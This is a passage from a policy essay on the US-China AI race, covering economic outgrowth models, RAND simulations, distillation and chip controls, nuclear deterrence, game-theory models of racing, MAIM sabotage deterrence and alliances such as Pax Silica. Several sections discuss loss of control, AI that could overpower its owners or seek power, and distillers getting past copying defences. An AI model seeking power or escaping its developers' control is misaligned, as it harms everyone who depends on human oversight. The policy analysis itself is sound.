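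A limit on the speed of growth also limits the gap between the leader and a rival. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and buildings might double in about a year. If output never grew faster than that, a rival one year behind would settle at half the leader's size, and a rival seven months behind at two thirds. For a rival one year behind to have only 1 per cent of the leader's output, the economy would have to double every eight weeks or so. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks might eventually be possible, but this claim concerns the limits of technology rather than the years just after AGI.

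#### The conditions

Davidson considers several objections and ends up with a demanding set of conditions for outgrowing the world:

1. Growth accelerates until output doubles at least every couple of years.
2. The country, or its trading bloc, produces more than half of the world's output. Otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it.
3. It accepts a temporary loss of output if it has to cut back trade, because no country makes everything it needs.
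4. It stops its new technologies from spreading.

The first condition is easier to meet than my eight-week figure suggests because the countries in his example differ in size.

By his formula, if the leader is growing at 3 per cent a year, a country two thirds its size is almost 17 years behind. China's economy is about two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, so a few months' lead in AI would add little to the head start that the United States has from its size. After adjusting for prices, however, China's economy is the larger one, and the same formula would put China ahead. The theory is therefore a poor guide to who would win, because the result depends on how one converts yuan into dollars.

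On the second condition, the United States has about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and thinks a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half. On the third, he imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its current level. The leader's share would stay the same, and at such growth rates its output would soon recover. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually.

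Davidson is least sure about the fourth condition. AGI would give the United States plenty of cognitive labor but not many more factories, and most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI system might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. The US government would have to ban sales that made both Americans and their customers richer to prevent this.

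He thinks a single country would probably make such an effort only if a small group had seized power there. A bloc of the United States and its allies might do it to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending current chip controls. Members might worry that some of them would later do the same to the rest, although a shared ideology could reassure them.

After 1945 the United States shared much of its technology with its allies, which reduced its economic lead but gave them reasons to join its institutions. A country that kept its technology to itself might stay ahead for longer, but it would have less to offer partners.

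A temporary economic lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a vastly larger economy. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources, and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

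### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, offers a more general model of when an early lead in AGI lasts. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. The term describes economic strength, and a country with such an advantage might still be unable to coerce anyone.

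The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. When hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the lead grows:

- Yearly change in the quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap
- Yearly change in the use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap

The number *b* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. If *a* is negative, the follower closes the quality gap by copying. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, and the gap widens by itself. Sytsma always sets *d* to be negative, because the follower also adopts AI and the leader eventually runs out of new uses for it.

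The lead grows if *a* + *d* is more than zero or if *b* × *c* is more than *a* × *d*. In one of his examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so copying is fast, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The lead grows without any self-improving AI because *b* × *c* is 0.81 and *a* × *d* is only 0.04. In another, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The lead fades because *b* × *c* is 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 for *a* × *d*.

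A shortage of hardware usually holds the leader back, because it cannot use its AI as widely as it would like. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage becomes a barrier for the follower, which has less to spend.

#### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers, giving the leader a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The table shows the results, with ranges that cover both fast and slow investment.

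| Head start | Runs in which the lead fades | Runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but had almost no effect on whether the lead faded. If the real world works like this, extending the American lead from one year to two matters less than the feedbacks that follow.

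In the remaining runs the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. After 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, which few people would call dominance.

The percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. The other 82 were among the roughly 1,500 runs that would have had a negative *a*. He drew *b* and *c* from the range zero to one, and says that nobody has evidence for their real values.

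The top of the range for *a* is also very high. Sytsma took an estimate that automated research could make software progress four times as fast, then assumed that half of that progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. The calculation applies only while the follower has no automated research of its own. At the top value, a leader whose AI started 10 per cent better than the follower's would have AI more than a million times better after ten years, even with no other feedback. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

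The model also assumes that AI can do every human job and stays under control. The model leaves out trade between the two economies, alliances and most political responses. Countries used these to deal with American strength after 1945, so the simulations are more useful for showing how a lead could grow than for judging whether it would.

#### When the follower resists

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective of his two policies restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. The other policy, limiting the leader's sales in other countries, prevented the gap in 15 per cent and 1 per cent of these runs respectively.

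Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His figures support this best for self-improving AI. Without self-improvement, force mattered a great deal. The weak version of the first policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 30 per cent of runs, and the strong version did so in 93 per cent. Sytsma did not simulate a leader restricting a follower, as the United States does with its chip controls.

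### How followers catch up

Chinese laboratories benefit from American progress in so many ways that ChinaTalk prefers the word *drafting*, a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind someone else. Distillation is the most disputed of these. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 covered more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax and 3.4 million by Moonshot. In September Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, about nine times the total for all the February cases.

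The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copier learned. IFP's estimate of six and a half months relies on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Beren (2026), whose company also distils other firms' models, is more sceptical, and argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use the copied material to prepare a model for the next stage of training. The large gains come in that next stage, when the model attempts problems that a computer can check and learns from its successes. Chinese laboratories could also pay experts at home to write the preparatory material, but distillation is cheaper.

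Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers offer access through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A company can hide its model's reasoning more easily than its actions. When Claude edits a customer's files and runs tests on them, the customer sees each step, and a rival can check whether the resulting program works and train on it.

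Laboratories also learn from each other without copying any model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* recounts that after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other reasoning models followed. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Ideas spread when researchers change jobs and gossip, and laboratories are more willing to spend money on something they know is possible. Followers can also save money by buying training data months later, when it is cheaper.

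Theft could close the gap faster. Soviet scientists still had to build a reactor and a bomb after Fuchs helped them, but a spy who copied a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would have the finished product. The thief's country would still need chips to run the model for millions of users and to train its successor, so one theft would not close the gap for long.

Foreign chips became harder to get in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it could rent fewer of them, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Huawei's chips are improving but have exchanged data with each other more slowly than Nvidia's, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the network capacity of one of Huawei's large systems at less than half that of Nvidia's.

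Most of these routes, with the main exception of domestic chipmaking, can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, because they depend on work the leader has already done. This would explain why Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023 without overtaking them.

Copying by Chinese laboratories affects the argument about slowing down. If American companies kept new models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have six months less progress to copy, so ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve or even widen the real gap. Limits on American research or compute would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

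### What would show the gap widening

People who want a larger lead rarely say how large it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Many still described China as catching up, although its models had consistently been behind on tests for the past year.

A Chinese lag of more than 14 months on an unchanged set of tests would be strong evidence that the gap was widening, because it would exceed any lag since 2023. A rise from seven months to nine would mean little by itself, because it could come from one strong American release or from new tests like those Artificial Analysis added in the autumn.

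The new defences against distillation should help test whether IFP or Beren is right about how much Chinese laboratories gain from copying. If the defences work, the lag should rise towards 13 months on IFP's view, as the material the laboratories have already collected goes out of date, but should hardly change on Beren's. Tighter rules on renting chips took effect at about the same time and could also lengthen the lag, but by IFP's figures even halving China's compute would add only about three months.

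The evidence for a self-sustaining research loop would be a laboratory improving its software faster and faster without a matching increase in chips or staff, while Chinese laboratories failed to do the same within a few months. Tests of released models could miss the start of such a loop, because the laboratory might keep its best systems for its own research. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company would be better placed to notice it.

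For the slower economic route, Sytsma would watch how quickly each country adopts AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. Governments and companies already publish figures on the first two. The third is much harder to measure because a developer's models improve for many reasons at once.

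## Whether a leader could overpower its rivals, and how they would respond

A leader in AI could force China to give way on its most important interests only if the leader could stop China from retaliating with nuclear weapons. The United States did not face this problem between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. China now has several hundred warheads in silos, on trucks and on submarines, and a few would be enough to destroy American cities.

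AI could in theory help the leader in three ways. It could locate every one of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, so that the leader could destroy them all at once. It could make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived. Or it could disable the computers and radio links that carry launch orders.

### Disarming a nuclear power

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of these would work reliably. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that nuclear states have many ways to protect their ability to retaliate, even without AGI of their own.

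A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Suppose the target has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each weapon. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike, so its leaders would have no good way to check an AI system's estimate of the odds.

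The target can make the task even harder with decoys and random movements. Fearon repeats a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of foreign navies. He also points out that some events are unpredictable however intelligent the observer is. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI system cannot know the result until the order goes out.

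Disabling command systems would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before they came back online. A country that feared such an attack could isolate its nuclear computers more strictly from outside networks and rely on printed code tables.

Missile defence also cannot stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Even missiles can be made harder to intercept by having them change course at random in flight.

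A state that can still destroy a few cities keeps much of its bargaining power. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by running a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but American superiority in warheads, soldiers and money has not made it give up its nuclear weapons.

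He accepts that AI could still help a state seize or defend territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI might therefore decide a limited war without allowing anyone to dominate the world.

The argument is weakest on timing, because Fearon concedes that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. A new class of submarine can take more than a decade to develop, so a country that fell behind suddenly would start with quicker steps, such as keeping more missiles on alert or letting officers, or even computers, launch them if they lost contact with the capital. Those steps would probably restore the threat of retaliation, but would also make an accidental war more likely.

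### Can anyone judge what superintelligence could do?

Critics reply that humans are in no position to make the judgment Fearon makes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla might think of strength and teeth, but not of a rifle. They add that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

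Fearon anticipated part of this. He argues that if we may assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Any intelligence also has limits, such as being unable to predict a private coin toss.

The gorilla comparison is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a disarming strike is impossible and any plan that relies on one. A president who struck first would risk losing several cities if the estimate behind the strike was wrong, and no human could check that estimate.

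Uncertainty is more dangerous when it affects the side that is behind. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might attack even if the rival could not do so. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could go to war because each believed it was ahead.

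In her chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps concludes from this that a faster and more open race might be safer, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. A faster race would help only if it stayed open, and competitors who think the prize is enormous have strong reasons to hide their progress.

### How the pursuit of dominance defeats itself

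Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if Fearon is wrong, and superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, racing to build it would be a terrible idea. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions that make a race attractive: superintelligence arrives in a sudden leap and overcomes nuclear deterrents, and governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

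On those assumptions, a government that is losing the race has a reason to attack, because it will lose its deterrent for good if it waits. Hacking or bombing the leader's data centres may start a war, but the government can hope that the war stays limited. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing and Moscow reason to be afraid.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might escape this danger and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. Washington might keep its project secret, but the huge data centres and large amounts of electricity it would need are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a contest so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes things worse,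 because rivals keep up if the project leaks and have more reason to attack it if it does not.

The winner could also lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if the assumptions behind a race are true, it is more likely and would do more damage. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. And one state could get that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

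In their example of how a rational government could accept such a risk, American leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they do not build it, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, with results they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, even though doing so endangers everyone.

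Even if the United States won the race and kept control of its AI, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces as over foreign rivals. The United States could therefore become a dictatorship, even if it had entered the race to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence.

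In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why a race also undermines safety research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous abilities, which is useful only if someone will stop when a model fails. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted would provide time for this work only if American leaders were willing to use the lead that way.

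#### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest against people who want an AI lead in order to overpower China. It is much weaker against the Trump administration's hope that the world will run on American chips and software, because a government can survive losing customers. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish racing to superintelligence from wanting to keep a general technological advantage.

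Anthropic's position is in between. Its published aim is to lead by a year or two and shape the rules, which might not alarm anyone enough to start a war. But a Chinese official who took Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines seriously would find a two-year American lead frightening, whatever Amodei meant to do with it.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not finish off the project, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. Past strikes on nuclear programs also support this doubt. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries they bombed had nuclear weapons.

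Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if the leader's AI were visibly improving itself. They also expect that an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race will prompt it to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made the same point in 2025, when researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries and many leading models were free to download. The evidence is a little less clear now that China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, though that is far short of a crash programme.

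### The race as a game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple model to examine when a country gains from racing. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI first.

The first country receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, because it will eventually use the technology too. Countries that go at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents accidents, misuse, war and loss of control.

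The prize for being first is *A* − *B*. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. The table shows what one country can expect from each choice in two cases with invented numbers, where *B* is 20, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 15.

| Prize and choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 80: baseline | 60 | 21 |
| Prize of 80: accelerate | 69 | 45 |
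| Prize of 40: baseline | 40 | 13 |
| Prize of 40: accelerate | 37 | 25 |

With a prize of 80, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 45 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back has no effect unless it can be enforced.

With a prize of 40, a country does better at the baseline pace as long as its rival stays there too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should do the same, so an agreement to stay at the baseline depends on each country trusting the other to keep it. In this example, the incentives change at a prize of 50.

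A country also needs to trust its rival more when the prize is larger. With a prize of 40, it should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. With a prize of 20, 40 per cent is enough. In general, the confidence required is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) divided by *c*.

Katzke and Futerman think a race between rational states is a trust problem of this kind, and a fairly easy one. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. With those payoffs, a state needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this result depends on racing alone being almost as bad as racing together. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be 50 per cent sure.

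Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma instead. They lower the payoff for a mutual race because it is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A rival one step behind might be safe from domination even if a rival 15 steps behind would not be, and a rival could use theft or sabotage to stay close. After these changes, racing alone has exactly the same payoff as mutual restraint.

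That is not quite enough to make restraint the better choice, because a country still does better by racing if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

In the RAND model, a smaller prize or a higher cost favours restraint. If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller than advocates of a race believe, and if Katzke and Futerman are right, the cost is higher. A president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" discourages restraint, because he encourages both sides to think that the prize is everything. A leader could shrink the prize by raising *B*, for instance by promising to share the benefits of AI, if the rival believed the promise.

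The model assumes that the expected harm from a disaster is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which makes it more favourable to racing than it might otherwise be. Under this assumption, a country that expects its rival to race adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer did make a disaster more likely, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that had already accelerated. In the example with a prize of 40, holding back would be better if the second racer added more than 12 to the expected harm.

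Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose the prize is again 80 and each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if the baseline pace earns at least 1 more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 9 more. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far off, but even then the condition may be hard to meet, because companies with better models tend to earn more.

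### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states use threats to deter each other from building superintelligence. A state that saw a competitor getting close would sabotage the project secretly, attack its computers openly if that failed, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. Each side would expect this, so neither would attempt such a project. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

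Nuclear deterrence is easier to maintain than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on whatever it knows about the rival's research and without an agreed limit on how much progress is too much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the idea worth studying but raise several objections:

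- **Escalation.** AI may help developers secure their systems so well that hacking and sabotage stop working. Only missiles would then be left.
- **Mistakes.** A government might wrongly conclude that a particular data centre was training a dangerous model and fire on it.
- **Belief.** The threat works only if leaders on both sides know about it and take it seriously.
- **Time.** Better methods and chips will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, and it is hard to bomb an idea.
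- **Loss of control.** Each side would want AI systems that could outwit and overpower the other's, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

MAIM could delay superintelligence while researchers and governments prepare for it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether MAIM would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would. That makes it easier to defend as an emergency measure than as an arrangement between two countries that lasts for decades.

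Katzke and Futerman prefer a treaty with inspections, and think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This looks doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence train their commercial models in the same kind of data centre that such a project would use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Katzke and Futerman rely on, are less hopeful about AI in general. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they argue that its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate that inspectors would have to see each country's military and economic secrets.

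### Riding it out

RAND's "Rideout" strategy does not depend on an agreement with China. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an adversary whose AI is rapidly improving its armed forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

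They draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War more stable. Missile submarines, for example, let a country retaliate after any attack, so it had less reason to panic about falling behind. In the RAND game's terms, a country that can protect itself loses less by coming second, so the prize for coming first is smaller.

Rideout conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable. If the United States started protecting its data centres while it was ahead, China might think it would soon be unable to stop the American project, and so have a reason to attack before the defences were ready. Washington could reduce this danger by reassuring China about its intentions, an approach Mueller discusses in his earlier chapter, but this is difficult for a country that refuses to slow down.

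The strategy also depends on Fearon being roughly right, because defences that can cope with gradual improvements may be useless against a sudden leap. Rideout does not restrict the pace of AI, so it does little to reduce the danger that developers lose control of their own systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest a modest addition that would address this danger directly. Countries could share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States shared safety knowledge in this way during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

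### What restrained Washington in 1945–49

Truman had several reasons not to use the American atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union, and not all of them would restrain a leader in AI. He had too few bombs to stop the Red Army from overrunning western Europe, needed British bases to deliver them, hated the idea of killing civilians, and expected the monopoly to last until about 1953.

As long as China can retaliate, a United States that leads in AI has more to fear from attacking it than Truman had from attacking the Soviet Union. The Red Army threatened American allies, but China can strike American cities as well.

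The other restraints look weaker. Bombs took years to make in large numbers, but a developer can copy a finished model in hours and run as many copies as its chips allow. A president who shared Truman's horror at killing civilians would have less reason to hold back from an attack that seemed likely to disable China's launch computers without killing anyone. A leader that expected its advantage to last only months would be under more pressure to use it than Truman was.

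The follower's position has changed even more. Stalin could not have destroyed the American plutonium works at Hanford, because he had no aircraft that could reach it and return. He spied and built his own bomb instead. Today China could attack American data centres with hackers, and with missiles if it were willing to risk nuclear war. The peace of the late 1940s is therefore poor evidence that a rival would refrain from attacking while the leader pulled ahead.

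Loss of control had almost no equivalent in 1945, since a bomb in storage does nothing by itself. The closest was a fear that the first atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, later said that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. The scientists calculated how quickly burning air would lose heat, concluded that the fire could not spread, and went ahead with the test. Nobody knows how to do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and a government in a race would have less time to look for one.

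## Whether other states would join an order built on AI

A leader that cannot safely overpower its rivals has to give other countries a reason to accept its rules. After 1945 the United States offered credit, access to its huge market and military protection, and accepted some limits on how it used its power.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. In the one most favourable to Washington, copying is hard, China is not racing, and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. Even then, Sullivan and Feldman think the country would have to build a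 democratic AI order that other countries trusted, a task they compare with that of 1945 but expect to be far more difficult.

### What a leader could offer

Credit is the hardest part of the postwar offer to match. In the late 1940s the United States sent dollars to its partners, whereas much of the money in AI flows to American companies. When Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, AI and chip companies offered advanced technology in return for oil money and cheap energy, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). The United States was the world's main creditor in 1945 and is now its largest net debtor, so it can more easily offer partners access to its technology than the money to buy it.

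Protection is easier to offer. According to *AI wars*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 so that others could first repair the security flaws the model had exposed. A country that led in AI could give its allies' banks, hospitals and power companies the same head start. A lead of a few months would be enough, because the defenders only have to finish before a rival has a model that can find the same flaws. Each new model would find more flaws, so members would have a reason to stay, but only while the country kept its lead.

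Many governments also want help to build and run AI themselves. The organisers of an international meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026 collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States took part in the meeting only at working level.

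A leader in AI would have to accept limits on its own power. A partner that ran its hospitals on American models would need assurance that Washington could not switch them off during a dispute over tariffs. Washington could promise a long notice period, let partners keep copies of the models they rely on, or give them votes on who may buy chips. These promises would have drawbacks for Washington. A partner might let its copy leak, and Malaysia might use a vote on chip licences to delay a rule aimed at China. Washington's arrangements so far have focused more on protecting and selling technology than on limiting American power.

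### The export programme

President Trump ordered a programme in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. The Commerce Department received 78 applications between April and June 2026. On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Each package has five layers: hardware, data tools, models, security, and applications for particular industries.

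The members are companies, and foreign governments take part only as customers. According to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a consortium gets faster decisions on export licences, priority for federal finance and introductions to foreign buyers in return for submitting its package to review. Selection does not bring a contract, so by mid-November the programme had produced only a catalogue. From 30 November companies can also apply to form a consortium around a single deal, with only the layers it needs.

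Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If Microsoft would have built a data centre in a rich country without help, Washington gains no influence by speeding up the paperwork. Marshall aid gave governments goods they could not otherwise have paid for. The nearest equivalent today would be to finance AI in countries too poor to attract companies, which Sullivan and Feldman suggest doing through the government's Development Finance Corporation.

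### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain group, is the closest thing to a new alliance. It covers what AI depends on, including minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 parties had done so by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Thirty-five countries signed a separate, looser statement on the opportunities of AI. The European Union joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has endorsed the declaration without signing it.

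Pax Silica's members have promised very little. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes the Pax Silica declaration as a serious statement of intent that does not bind countries as a treaty would. On 15 November 2026 ten members went further with the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the European Union nor the Netherlands, the home of ASML, was among them.

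The ten agreed on the need to protect technology whose theft or transfer would give a hostile country a military advantage or undue economic leverage, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure hubs for trade, and security. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, contains no budget, deadlines, votes or penalties. The trade agreement of 1947, by contrast, committed its members to specific tariff cuts. The participants also had to compromise on vocabulary. According to a footnote, some of them mean artificial intelligence when the declaration refers to "super intelligence".

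The practical results are also modest. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, announced a scheme called Pax Pass, which would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama with advance approval and cargo checks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported in August that the department had launched a programme to speed up this trade. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* called for investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals or construction by the group's first anniversary in December 2026. It named SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates as proposed investors, so partners would again supply the capital.

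The most tangible project, an industrial hub in the Philippines, is in dispute. More than 500 academics and union leaders have signed a statement against it. They object that the plans are secret and that the country's resources would go into technology that would not directly benefit Filipinos. HeadTopics' *SCRAP Pax Silica Coalition Opposes US-Led Tech Initiative in Manila* also reports that the authorities have told an indigenous Aeta community to leave its ancestral land by December. The Philippine trade department said nobody would sign the agreement at the regional summit in November. The US alliance with Japan survived similar disputes over American bases after the war, but Washington had to improve the terms.

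### Chip licences and the dialogue with Beijing

The day after the San Francisco meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips for overseas data centres. The rule extends licensing to Singapore and four other countries and restricts sales of computing power through intermediaries. It also revokes a January 2025 rule in which the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips.

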